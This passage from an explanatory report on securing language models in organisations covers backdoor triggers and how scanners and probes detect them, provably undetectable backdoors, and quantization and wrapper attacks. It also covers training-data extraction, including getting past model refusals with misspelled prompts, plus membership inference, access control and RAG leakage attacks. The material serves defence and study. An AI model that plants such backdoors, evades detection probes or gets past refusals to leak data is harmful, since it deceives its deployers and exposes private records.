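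Testing works better if the clinic uses its own material. An attacker targeting the clinic might choose its name, folder names or form headings as triggers, and a public benchmark wouldn't include those. The clinic should also run each prompt several times. If a trigger works in 2% of attempts, a single attempt will almost certainly miss it, while 32 attempts have a 48% chance of catching it.

### Reconstructing the trigger from the weights

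A firm that has the weights can search for the trigger directly. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that does this without being given the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It works because backdoored models tend to memorize the examples used to plant the backdoor.

The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally open a chat message and lets it generate text. A backdoored model often responds with fragments of the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects many such outputs and picks out suspicious strings. It then adds each string to ordinary prompts and measures the effect. A real trigger tends to make the output much less random, because the model favours one fixed answer. It also changes the model's attention, the calculation that determines how much each part of the input influences the next word,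 so that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The scanner ranks the candidate triggers, and an analyst can check them by typing them into the model.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger, because Microsoft found that part of one often activates the backdoor. In some models a single token was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the original trigger could activate a backdoor. Souly's team saw more precise backdoors, with one poisoned Llama model behaving normally 93% of the time when given a phrase that resembled the trigger. These results don't strictly conflict, since a similar phrase isn't the same as a fragment of the real trigger, but they show that a scanner can't rely on similar phrases to activate a backdoor.

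Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, both clean and deliberately backdoored. The company calls the scanner effective, with few false alarms, but its announcement gives no detection rates. The method works best when the trigger always produces the same output. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models whose hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next.

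Triggers that are a topic or a tone look even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model whose backdoor responded to users who sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor. That text, a question about a book title, wouldn't have activated it. The researchers tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, not the whole program, so the result is evidence of a weakness but doesn't measure how often the scanner fails.

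A positive result from such a scanner is therefore much stronger evidence than a negative one. If the scanner produces a string that makes the model misbehave, the clinic has proof, but if it finds nothing, the model may be clean or it may have a kind of backdoor the scanner misses. A firm that rents a model through an API can't run the scan.

### Inspecting the model's internal activations

To produce each word of its response to a prompt, a model calculates millions of intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple formula that combines some of them into a score, and researchers can tune it so that the score rises when the model is about to misbehave. A firm could run a probe on every request and might catch a backdoor in use, even without knowing the trigger.

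*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that probes reached an AUROC above 99% on test models that researchers had deliberately backdoored. That means a randomly chosen triggered prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes worked even though their tuning examples didn't include the trigger. However, an attacker who knew about a probe could train a model to evade it, and a probe tuned on one model family may not work on another. A probe that wrongly flags 1% of normal requests would also produce 100 false alarms a day at a clinic that handles 10,000 normal requests a day.

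Finding the activations that respond to a trigger doesn't necessarily show how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into separate patterns. Some patterns distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but didn't control the language switch. Suppressing some other patterns did prevent the switch. The researchers found the patterns by using triggers they already knew, which the clinic couldn't do.

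### A mathematical limit on detection

Better scanners can't solve the problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves this, under certain assumptions, for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as "grant the loan" and "refuse the loan". In the proof, the attacker trains the classifier and hands it to a customer.

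In one version, the attacker adds a check that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its digital signature, and reverses the model's answer if the signature is valid. He has the private key, so he can slightly alter any loan application to get the result he wants. A customer who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find even one case where the model misbehaves, and cryptographers assume that no realistic amount of computing can do that. But a customer who can read the model's internals might notice the check.

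The other version stays hidden even from a customer who has the weights and all the training data. The attacker secretly draws the random numbers used at the start of training from a slightly skewed distribution. To tell these numbers from ordinary ones, the customer would have to solve a problem that researchers believe is infeasible. The proof covers only simple kinds of model in which the random numbers in the first layer stay fixed during training, which isn't how modern language models are built.

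The proofs rule out a scanner that catches every possible backdoor, but they don't show that backdoors from planted web pages are undetectable. Someone who can only post web pages doesn't control the model's design or its starting weights, and the poisoned models in Microsoft's tests contained traces that a scanner could find. A dishonest model publisher controls both, and is therefore a greater threat to the clinic than a stranger who poisons an honest publisher's data. Scanning a model can't replace deciding whether to trust its publisher.

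### Changes made after testing

A test result applies only to the exact model tested. Quantization, the usual way to compress a model, stores each weight less precisely, which can change what the model does. For example, a tiny model might have two weights of 0.14 each and warn about a drug interaction if they add up to more than 0.25. They add up to 0.28, so it gives the warning. Rounding to one decimal place reduces each weight to 0.1 and the total to 0.2, so the model no longer gives the warning.

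Compressing a model by rounding its weights usually leaves its behaviour much the same, because the errors mostly cancel out across billions of weights. But an attacker can make the two versions behave differently. Any weight between 0.05 and 0.15 rounds to 0.1, for example, so the attacker can adjust the full-size weights within such ranges without changing the compressed model. Egashira and colleagues used this method in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) to make models that behaved well at full size and badly once compressed.

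Fine-tuning can also bring out hidden behaviour. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning itself was the trigger, so training the model on the clinic's own harmless notes could activate a backdoor. An adapter may come from a different publisher and have its own backdoor. The clinic has to test the model and adapter together, because separate tests wouldn't show how they behave in combination.

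Attackers can also change a model's output through the files that accompany its weights. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) altered the output of fifteen language and image models by changing only a configuration file and the wrapper, a program that prepares the model's input and edits its answer. The attack works only if the victim runs the attacker's wrapper, and running untrusted software is always risky. But a firm that verified only the weights wouldn't notice the attack.

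The clinic's test report should therefore list the digest of every file that affects an answer, including the adapter, tokenizer, chat template, configuration and wrapper, and the server should reject any file that doesn't match. The report must also record the loading settings, because some programs compress the weights as they load them. The file on disk then still matches its digest, but the server runs different weights from the ones the clinic tested.

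Five adapters at two levels of compression give ten versions of one model, and each needs its own tests. The clinic could drop the tablet version and have tablets send their questions to the server, which would halve the testing but leave staff without the assistant whenever the network is down.

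## Deciding whose data may enter the weights

The clinic now wants to fine-tune its tested model on patients' notes, and the engineering firm wants to do the same with its contracts. Both keep these documents on file servers that check every request against the document's access control list (ACL), the list of users and groups allowed to read it, before sending the file.

Fine-tuning blends thousands of documents into one set of weights, which the model uses to answer every user. The weights don't keep each document as a separate record, so the model can't look up a single contract and refuse it to a particular user. A firm therefore has to choose before training which documents to include and who may use the resulting model.

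### Extracting text from a model

A model has memorized a text if its weights contain enough information to reproduce it almost word for word. In training-data extraction, an attacker gets the model to output memorized text. Researchers usually test for this by giving the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checking whether it continues with the other 50.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a book's opening words and asked it to continue exactly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers resent the instruction with random misspellings and shuffled words until one version worked. Then they kept asking for more. They counted only near-exact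 passages of at least 100 words. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they got these results:

| Model | Altered instructions tried | Share of the book recovered | Cost of asking for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank them. It also shows an unusually successful case. Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, even though the researchers mainly chose books that an earlier study found another model had heavily memorized. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended, and every model failed at the first step. All four companies have since released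 newer models, which the study didn't test.

A patient's phone number appears in far fewer places than the text of a bestseller. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured how often such details must appear in the training data before they can be extracted. They fine-tuned four small models, with 1 to 2 billion weights, on ordinary examples mixed with email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing 1 to 50 times. In their tests, the attacker knew the text just before the address or number and asked the model to continue it.

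In one experiment, researchers planted the same 50 details at different frequencies in Gemma-2-2B. They extracted none of the details that appeared once, 36% of those that appeared 5 times, 90% at 10 times and 98% at 50. The number of repetitions needed varied between models. In the main experiment, they extracted 64.4% of the details from LLaMA-3.2-1B after 10 appearances but almost none from Gemma-3-1B, where it took 50 appearances to extract 61.7%. A firm therefore can't test one model and assume that the same amount of repetition is safe in another.

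A clinic may have ten notes about one patient, each with her phone number at the top. A program that deletes duplicate documents would keep all ten because the notes differ. Removing names, addresses and numbers before training works better, but according to *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026), this reduces leakage but does not necessarily eliminate it. A note that mentions a patient's rare disease and unusual job can identify her without her name.

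### Working out who was in the training data

Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, which can be harmful by itself. If a clinic fine-tunes a model only on notes about patients with HIV, anyone who learns that a man's note was among them also learns his diagnosis. The attacker needs the text of the note, or something close to it.

The attack uses the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text. Models usually predict their training texts slightly better than other texts. But some texts are easy to predict even if the model never trained on them, so a low loss is weak evidence by itself. In one of the strongest attacks, called LiRA, the attacker trains many reference models, some with the note and some without it. He then checks which group's losses on the note are more like the loss of the clinic's model.

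This takes so much computing that researchers had tried it only on small models and datasets. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with up to 1 billion weights, and used 128 reference models for most attacks. They scored the attack by AUROC, on which guessing gives 0.5. When the models had gone through a typical amount of training data once, as is common in pretraining, the attack always scored below 0.7, and it scored 0.553 on the largest model.

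Repeated passes through the same data help the attacker. An attack on a model with 44 million weights scored 0.620 after the model made one pass through its dataset, and 0.744 after it made two passes through half of it. Fine-tuning often involves several passes through a small dataset, so the clinic has more reason to worry about membership inference than a developer who trains on the whole web. Noor and colleagues made three passes and used a different attack, which scored between 0.51 and 0.74 in their main comparison and above 0.96 on several models they had trained with other settings.

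An attacker who can tell that a text was in the training data can't necessarily extract it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA marked most confidently as training data for one model. Of these, 713 were in the training data, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. The easiest of these to extract would still have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Noor and colleagues likewise found that their membership scores barely predicted which phone numbers and addresses they could extract. The clinic therefore has to test for the two attacks separately.

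### A clearance rule for fine-tuned models

*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a September 2025 position paper by Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft, proposes a rule that doesn't depend on any of these success rates. A user may use a fine-tuned model only if they are allowed to read every document the firm tuned it on. If the model repeats one of those documents word for word, the user sees only text they could already open.

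The rule also prevents leaks that extraction tests miss. A model tuned on pay policy might reveal to an engineer how bonuses will change without copying a sentence. A filter that searches answers for names and account numbers would let this through, since it can't identify which documents an answer came from or determine whether the engineer may read them.

Suppose the engineering firm has four employees and four documents:

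| | Staff handbook | Price list | Lisbon contract | Salary bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, purchasing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben, legal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chloe, engineering | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| David, human resources | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Nobody may read all four documents, so nobody could use a model tuned on all of them. The firm needs a group of users and a group of documents in which every user may read every document. Mathematicians call this a biclique. The table contains four that the firm can't enlarge without breaking the rule:

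| Documents in the model | Who may use it | Users × documents |
|---|---|---|
| Handbook | Ana, Ben, Chloe, David | 4 |
| Handbook, price list | Ana, Ben, Chloe | 6 |
| Handbook, price list, Lisbon contract | Ana, Ben | 6 |
| Handbook, salary bands | David | 2 |

Adding the price list to a model tuned on the handbook excludes David, and then adding the Lisbon contract excludes Chloe too. Bhatt and colleagues score each biclique by multiplying its number of users by its number of documents, which favours a balance between the two. The model without the contract (three users, two documents) and the model with it (two users, three documents) both score 6, so the firm has to decide whether the contract would improve the model enough to justify excluding Chloe.

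If an administrator names the users, the software only has to collect the documents that all of them may read. Otherwise, it looks for the biclique with the highest score. No known method does this quickly for every large set of permissions, so Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut. The software takes each distinct ACL in turn and collects every document that everyone on the list may read. It then adds any other users who may read all of those documents.

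The shortcut finds all four models in the table because each group of users is also the ACL of one of the documents. It can miss the best model when no document's ACL exactly matches that model's group of users. Suppose the firm had only two documents, one open to Ana, Ben and Chloe and the other to Ana, Ben and David. The shortcut would find two models, each tuned on one document for three users, with a score of 3. It would miss the model tuned on both documents for Ana and Ben, which scores 4. The models it does find still satisfy the rule, so missing a better one reduces usefulness without compromising secrecy.

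Bhatt and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, report that a first version of this method is part of the company's Copilot Tuning product, which lets large organisations fine-tune models on their own data. They don't report how many users or documents the resulting models cover.

Coverage could be a serious problem if employees may use a model only when they are allowed to read everything it was tuned on. If each employee had a 99% chance of being allowed to read any given document, independently of the others, about 37% of staff could use a model tuned on 100 documents, and under 1% could use one tuned on 500. Real permissions tend to follow departments, so a model for one department can cover many more documents than this suggests. Chat logs are harder to cover because only the support engineers at the engineering firm may read everyone's chats, so at most those engineers could use a model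 tuned on the logs.

The rule also depends on accurate ACLs. The redundancy spreadsheet in the folder with the wrong settings would have passed the check, and the model would have learned the names on it. ACLs also change. If Ben moves to another department and loses permission to read the Lisbon contract, he must also lose access to the model. The firm should therefore store the list of training documents with the model and recheck their ACLs whenever someone signs in. Bhatt and colleagues leave changing and mistaken ACLs to future work.

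### Differential privacy

Differential privacy takes a different approach. It limits how much any one record can affect the trained model, so the firm could in principle give the model to people who may not read the records. A training method *M* has this property if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and for any set *S* of possible models,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

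The probabilities come from random choices the method makes during training. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stronger guarantee, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases that exceed the limit. Suppose training without a patient's note has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that reveals her diagnosis. With ε = 2 and δ too small to matter, adding her note can raise that chance to at most 7.4 in a million, because *e*² is about 7.4.

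This guarantee covers only one record. If 50 notes mention the diagnosis, adding each one can multiply the chance by up to *e*², so the limit for the group is ε = 100. That allows a factor of *e*^100, a 44-digit number. A one-in-a-million chance could rise to certainty within that limit. The allowance δ also grows with the size of the group.

Bhatt and colleagues argue that groups of records are the normal case in a company, because the data an employee is not allowed to read usually spans many related documents. To keep ε at 2 for a group of 50, the company would need ε = 0.04 for each record. They believe training would then require so much noise that the model would have no practical use.

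The usual method for training with differential privacy is DP-SGD. During training, each example produces a gradient, a list of proposed changes to the weights. DP-SGD shrinks ("clips") any gradient above a fixed size, which limits the influence of any one example. It then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients to hide much of the influence that remains.

Noor and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning, clipping alone and DP-SGD with ε = 5. For LLaMA-3.2-1B, clipping alone cut extraction of data that appeared ten times from 64.4% to nearly zero, but they still extracted all the data that appeared 50 times. For Gemma-3-1B, clipping alone raised extraction of data that appeared 50 times from 61.7% to 83.3%.

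Attacks on models trained with DP-SGD extracted nothing in 9,600 tests, including 960 on details that appeared 50 times. For 50 appearances at ε = 5, the formal limit is 250, which guarantees no meaningful protection, so the method protected these details far better than guaranteed. The tests used only simple attacks, with at most ten random attempts per detail, and a more determined attacker might do better. Bhatt and colleagues are right that a company can't rely on the guarantee for large groups of documents, but the experiment suggests DP-SGD is still worth considering as a second layer of protection.

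Its main drawback is the loss of quality. Noor and colleagues tested the models on sorting news stories into four topics and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither:

| Model | News topics, ordinary | News topics, DP-SGD | Sentence pairs, ordinary | Sentence pairs, DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 90.1% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.9% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
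| Gemma-3-1B | 89.6% | 74.7% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 88.7% | 47.8% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

VaultGemma-1B learned nothing useful about the sentence pairs under DP-SGD, since guessing would also get about a third of them right. The researchers used the same learning rate for all three methods, and a different one might reduce these losses under DP-SGD.

Google pretrained VaultGemma-1B from scratch with differential privacy. After ordinary fine-tuning, it scored 20 points lower on sentence pairs than Gemma-3-1B, a model of similar size from the same family. Private pretraining probably explains some of that gap, though the two models may differ in other ways. The privacy guarantee covers individual passages of the pretraining text, but not anything a firm adds later. Once the model had undergone ordinary fine-tuning, Noor and colleagues extracted 45.8% of the details that appeared 50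 times in the fine-tuning data.

Hospitals sometimes try to protect records through federated training, in which each hospital trains a common model on its own records and shares only the changes to the weights. *TRAP* (2026) points out that these changes still contain memorized details from the records. It proposes a penalty during training to discourage memorization. In tests on models with up to 8 billion weights, it reports much less leakage in the worst cases, with little loss of quality.

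### Teaching a model to respect permissions

A firm might prefer a single model for everybody that gives each user only the information that user may see. The simplest way to attempt this is to state the user's permissions in the system prompt. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions about hospital documents, with users at four levels of permission. Without these instructions, Llama 3.1 8B disclosed restricted details in 96.8% of tests. Adding them cut the rate to 9.0%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 97.0% to only 42.2%, so the same instructions can work much better on one model than on another.

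PERMIT changes a model's activations while the model produces an answer. The researchers compared a model's activations for the same question with and without a statement of the user's permissions. Most of the difference followed a few patterns. In Qwen2.5-7B, 13 of a possible 3,584 patterns accounted for 80% of it. PERMIT trains a small correction for each permission level, which shifts the activations along such patterns and leaves the model's own weights unchanged.

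The better of PERMIT's two versions leaked in 0.0% of the tests on Llama and 2.5% on Qwen. When users tried tricks such as claiming to be administrators, Llama leaked in 1.0% of cases with PERMIT and 14.0% with rules in the prompt instead. The answers were nearly as accurate as the unprotected model's.

Members of the same team developed a similar method that requires no training. In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) average a model's activations over sample questions for each department. When an employee asks a question, the software measures the distance between the model's activations and the average for that employee's department. It changes nothing if the distance is small, refuses to answer if it is very large, and otherwise pushes the activations towards the employee's own department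 and away from the others.

In normal use, restricted terms appeared in answers at a rate of 0.5% to 0.9%, depending on the model. This measure would miss a secret that the model paraphrased. Attackers who pretended to have another role succeeded in 8.4% to 10.1% of attempts, compared with 27.8% to 31.0% when the rules were only in the prompt. Answers took 10% to 25% longer.

An employee can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed is 58%. At 1.0% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, but an attacker who finds one wording that works can keep using it.

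This is why Bhatt and colleagues count only deterministic checks as protection. A deterministic check gives the same answer every time for the same user and document, however the user phrases the question. These checks can still fail when an ACL is wrong or a developer forgets to call them, as CodeWall reported of 22 endpoints at McKinsey. But an administrator can find these faults and fix them for every later request, whereas nobody can list all the wordings that might get past a model.

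Sun and colleagues don't claim a formal guarantee for PERMIT, and recommend it as an addition to ordinary access control. Their experiments don't show whether it can hold back memorized data, because the restricted details were in the text they gave the model. An ordinary program could have deleted those details before the model saw them. Neither team fine-tuned a model on restricted documents and then tried to extract the documents from it.

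### Removing data from a trained model

A patient may withdraw her consent, or the firm may find that a contract should never have been in the training data. The most reliable remedy is to retrain without the document, starting from a version of the model that was not trained on it. If the document was used only in fine-tuning, the firm can return to the original downloaded model and repeat just the fine-tuning. If it was in the pretraining data, the developer would have to repeat all of the training, which is rarely realistic for one request. The firm also has to withdraw every other model that was trained on the document or derived from a model that was.

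Separate adapters make training data easier to remove. The engineering firm could train one adapter for each group of documents with the same ACL, which in the example means one for each document. Ana could use the adapters for the handbook, the price list and the Lisbon contract, and only David could use the handbook and salary adapters together. If the supplier demanded that the firm delete the contract, the firm would delete that adapter and every copy of it. The main weights would contain nothing from the contract, because training the adapter never changed them. This works only if the firm keeps the adapters separate, but some firms merge an adapter into the main weights to speed up the model. Deleting the adapter file then doesn't remove what the main weights gained from it.

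Zhang and colleagues object that separate adapters are expensive to train and hard to update when permissions change. Sun and colleagues add that the approach scales poorly as roles and permission levels multiply. If the firm has to remove one letter from an adapter trained on 500, it must retrain the adapter on the other 499. Training each adapter on fewer letters would reduce that work, but each would learn from less text.

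Unlearning is meant to avoid retraining altogether. Engineers adjust the finished model's weights until it no longer produces the unwanted text. But the weights may still contain the text, and a test that only prompts the model for it can't detect this.

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) show in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that a model can retain text it appears to have forgotten, although they studied post-training rather than a method of unlearning. They gave plot summaries to the versions of Llama 3.1 405B that Meta published before and after post-training, and measured how much of each book the model reproduced in runs of at least five words, over 100 answers per passage. The model reproduced up to 92.0% of a book before post-training and between 10.5% and 24.5% afterwards. When the researchers fine-tuned the post-trained version on Haruki Murakami's novels, it reproduced between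 49.7% and 80.3% of books by other authors. The fine-tuning data didn't include those books, so the text must have remained in the weights.

Fine-tuning had a similar effect on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels recovered about as much text as training on Murakami's, while computer-written stories led to very little recovery. The researchers conclude that training on real books restores access to text the model memorized in pretraining, and cite other work that found a similar effect with personal information. A five-word match is short, and across the three models only 5.6% of the recovered words were in passages of 50 words or more, though some of those passages were very long. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in passages of more than 50 words.

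Unlearning may remove more than post-training does, because it targets particular texts. But a firm shouldn't assume a text is gone just because the model no longer produces it on request. A stricter test would be to fine-tune a copy of the model on similar documents and try again to extract the text, then do the same with a model never trained on it. If the first model produces more of the text than the second, the text was still in its weights. If it doesn't, a different round of fine-tuning might still bring the text back.

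Hiding a text may be enough when users can only send the model questions, but it protects much less against someone who can fine-tune the model or has stolen its weights. A firm with a legal duty to delete a document should therefore delete the adapter or retrain the model.

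## Enforcing document permissions when a model retrieves text

The engineering firm can avoid most of these problems by keeping the Lisbon contract out of the model's weights and retrieving it when someone asks about it. The contract then stays a separate record that the application can give to Ana and withhold from Chloe. But the application searches a copy of the firm's files, and that copy often has no ACLs.

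### How a document loses its ACL

Suppose the contract is on SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, where only Ana and Ben may open it. Every night an indexing program signs in with its own account, reads the contract and cuts it into chunks. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that chunk size is a compromise, because large chunks bury the main point and small ones break up the meaning. An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for chunks with similar meanings. The program stores the text and the embeddings in a vector database. When someone asks a question, the application embeds it too, and the database returns the chunks with the closest embeddings, perhaps the top ten.

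None of these steps uses the ACL, so a program can copy the text from SharePoint without the permissions. The application's search account can read every chunk, so if Chloe asks about the supplier, the application adds passages to her prompt from a contract she can't open.

The indexing program therefore has to copy the permissions too. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a program that works out who may read each document, including people who inherit access from a folder, and stores the list with the text. It records permanent identifiers because email addresses change. It can read only the SharePoint sites that an administrator has individually given it access to, in keeping with the principle of least privilege.

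Every chunk needs its own copy of the document's access list. In Azure AI Search, Microsoft's search service, a chunk without one doesn't reach the people who should see it, which is inconvenient but safe. A home-made filter that treats an empty list as "public" would show the chunk to everyone. The copy can also be incomplete. Microsoft's preview version for SharePoint doesn't support guest users or links that open a file to the whole organisation, so some people who can open a file on SharePoint won't find it through the assistant.

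### Filtering before the search or after it

To keep the model from receiving text that the user can't open, an application can filter before the search, so that the database searches only the chunks the user may read. It can also search everything and then remove the forbidden chunks before passing the rest to the model.

According to Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)*, Azure AI Search builds a filter from the user's sign-in token and adds it to the query. If it can't look up the user's permissions, it returns an error instead of a partly filtered list. The application has to pass on the user's token for this to work. Two preview versions from 2025 returned every document when the application sent only its own key, so a developer who forgot the token could have exposed the whole index. Microsoft changed this in November 2025.

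OpenFGA, an open-source service that stores permissions and answers questions about them, calls filtering after the search the most common approach. The application fetches some candidates, asks OpenFGA which of them the user may view, and drops the rest. OpenFGA suggests fetching two or three times as many chunks as the model needs. Whether that is enough depends on how much of the index the user may read. If permission has nothing to do with relevance, the averages are:

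| Share of chunks the user may read | Readable chunks among the ten best | Chunks to fetch for ten readable ones |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 20 |
| 20% | 2 | 50 |
| 2% | 0.2 | 500 |

For the user who is allowed to read 2%, all ten of the best matches are forbidden 82% of the time (0.98^10). Fetching 30 chunks would give 0.6 readable ones on average. Fetching 500 would give at least ten readable ones only about 54% of the time, and the application would have to fetch about 780 to be 95% sure of getting ten.

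Whether a user is allowed to read a file is usually related to whether the file is relevant to their question. Ana mostly asks about suppliers, and she can read most of the firm's files on suppliers, so filtering her results after retrieval would work better than the table suggests. It would work worse for an engineer who asks about redundancies, because the closest matches are files he is not allowed to read.

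OpenFGA's *Search With Permissions* recommends checking permissions after the search if it returns few results or the user can read most of the collection. If the user can read only a small part of a large collection, about 1,000 documents at most, the application can first list those documents and then search only them. For users with access to many more documents, OpenFGA recommends keeping a local copy of the permissions next to the database.

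The two companies disagree about how safe it is to filter results after the search. Microsoft lists it as a mistake because the application has already received the forbidden text. That matters if the application writes its search results to a log or an error message, but the filter still keeps the text from reaching the model. An application can avoid most of the problem by fetching only the chunks' identifiers, checking permissions for each, and then loading the text of those that pass.

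Filtering before the search also has drawbacks. Vector databases rarely compare the question with every chunk. Many link each chunk to its neighbours in advance and follow the links towards closer matches, which works less well when most of the links lead to forbidden chunks. A firm can instead build a separate index for each role, but it then has to store a copy of each chunk for every role that may read it. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) gives an example with 10,000 chunks and three roles, where separate indexes take up 1.5 times the space of a shared one. *HONEYBEE* (2025) looks for arrangements in which only some roles share an index, so that a firm can decide how much extra storage to use for faster searches. This approach suits a company with a few dozen roles better than one where thousands of files each have their own ACL.

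### Why filtering the answer comes too late

A third possibility is to give the model every document and inspect its answer. The inspecting program would have to recognise a forbidden fact however the model words it. If Chloe asks whether to plan around the Lisbon supplier next year, the model could answer "I would look for an alternative", revealing that the contract is ending without quoting it.

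A line in the prompt such as "do not show contracts to engineers" has the same weakness, because it tells the model to withhold text it has already received. The models in the PERMIT experiments didn't reliably follow such instructions. Having a language model make the access decision beforehand doesn't help much. *ARBITER* (2025) tested this with made-up roles and reports 85% accuracy. If the errors were independent, all ten decisions for a ten-chunk answer would be right only about 20% of the time. Looking up a name in an ACL is more reliable and takes less computing. A model might still help an administrator propose ACLs for old files that have none.

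Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, measured how much text attackers can extract when the model's own restraint is the main barrier. They ran six published attacks against assistants built on fourteen language models, with four collections of documents: scientific claims, medical texts, financial questions and the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron. The attacker could only ask questions and read the answers, and had 200 attempts. A score of 100% would mean that every attempt extracted a full set of chunks that no earlier attempt had reached. These are the results for the Enron emails with the six models that the researchers tested most fully:

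| Model | Most successful attack | Least successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash | 88.3% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.2% | 3.3% |
| o4-mini | 73.7% | 3.4% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 70.2% | 6.0% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 65.3% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.4% | 0.1% |

A firm that tests its assistant with only one attack could badly misjudge how vulnerable it is. One attack scored 88.3% against Gemini-3-flash but 6.8% against DeepSeek-V3, while a different attack scored 64.4% against DeepSeek-V3.

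An attack has to make the system retrieve new chunks and make the model repeat them. Zhang and colleagues found that multiplying the rates for these two steps roughly predicts how much the attack extracts. For example, one attack reached 87.4% of the possible chunks and got Gemini-3-flash to repeat text in 88.5% of attempts. The product is 77.3%, and the attack extracted 72.3%.

Models that were better at following instructions tended to leak more. The correlation was 0.578, which accounts for about a third of the variation between models. Assistants whose answers stuck more closely to the retrieved documents also leaked more. Summarising the chunks before the model saw them reduced leakage but made the answers less faithful to the documents.

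Zhang and colleagues also tested filters with one model and one collection. A filter for suspicious questions cut five of the six attacks below 1%. By disguising the request as an ordinary task, the researchers still extracted up to 59.6%, and up to 30.0% after adding a second filter that blocked answers too similar to the retrieved text.

The assistants in these tests didn't check whether the attacker was allowed to read a chunk. With such a check, the same attacks could extract only text the attacker can already open. The results matter more for a publisher that sells access to a database, because its customers may ask about any document but may not copy the whole collection. ACLs can't express that distinction, so the publisher has to limit and monitor how much each customer retrieves.

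### When somebody loses access

Copied permissions go out of date. Suppose the indexing program runs every night from 2:00 to 2:40, and Ben moves to another department at 9:00 on Monday. How long he can still get the Lisbon contract through the assistant depends on how the administrator removes his access. In Microsoft's current preview, the possibilities are:

| What the administrator changes | When the assistant stops using the contract for Ben |
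|---|---|
| Removes Ben from a group that may read the contract | At his next question, once any stored copy of his group membership expires |
| Removes Ben from the contract's own ACL | Tuesday at 2:40, after 17 hours and 40 minutes |
| Removes Ben from the ACL of the folder, which the contract inherits | After someone requests a full refresh of permissions and the program runs again |

The first change takes effect quickly because the service looks up Ben's groups when he asks a question. The folder change is the dangerous one because the nightly program doesn't detect changes to a folder's permissions. Ben could keep his access through the service for months, even though SharePoint itself wouldn't let him open the file. Running the program every hour would shorten the delay in the second row to less than two hours, but it wouldn't shorten the delay in the third.

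In the project Microsoft describes, the customer accepted a limited delay in permission updates. Microsoft suggests scheduling more frequent runs for sensitive content and having SharePoint trigger an update whenever permissions change. For firms that need SharePoint's full set of permissions, it recommends sending each search to SharePoint itself, which avoids copying permissions.

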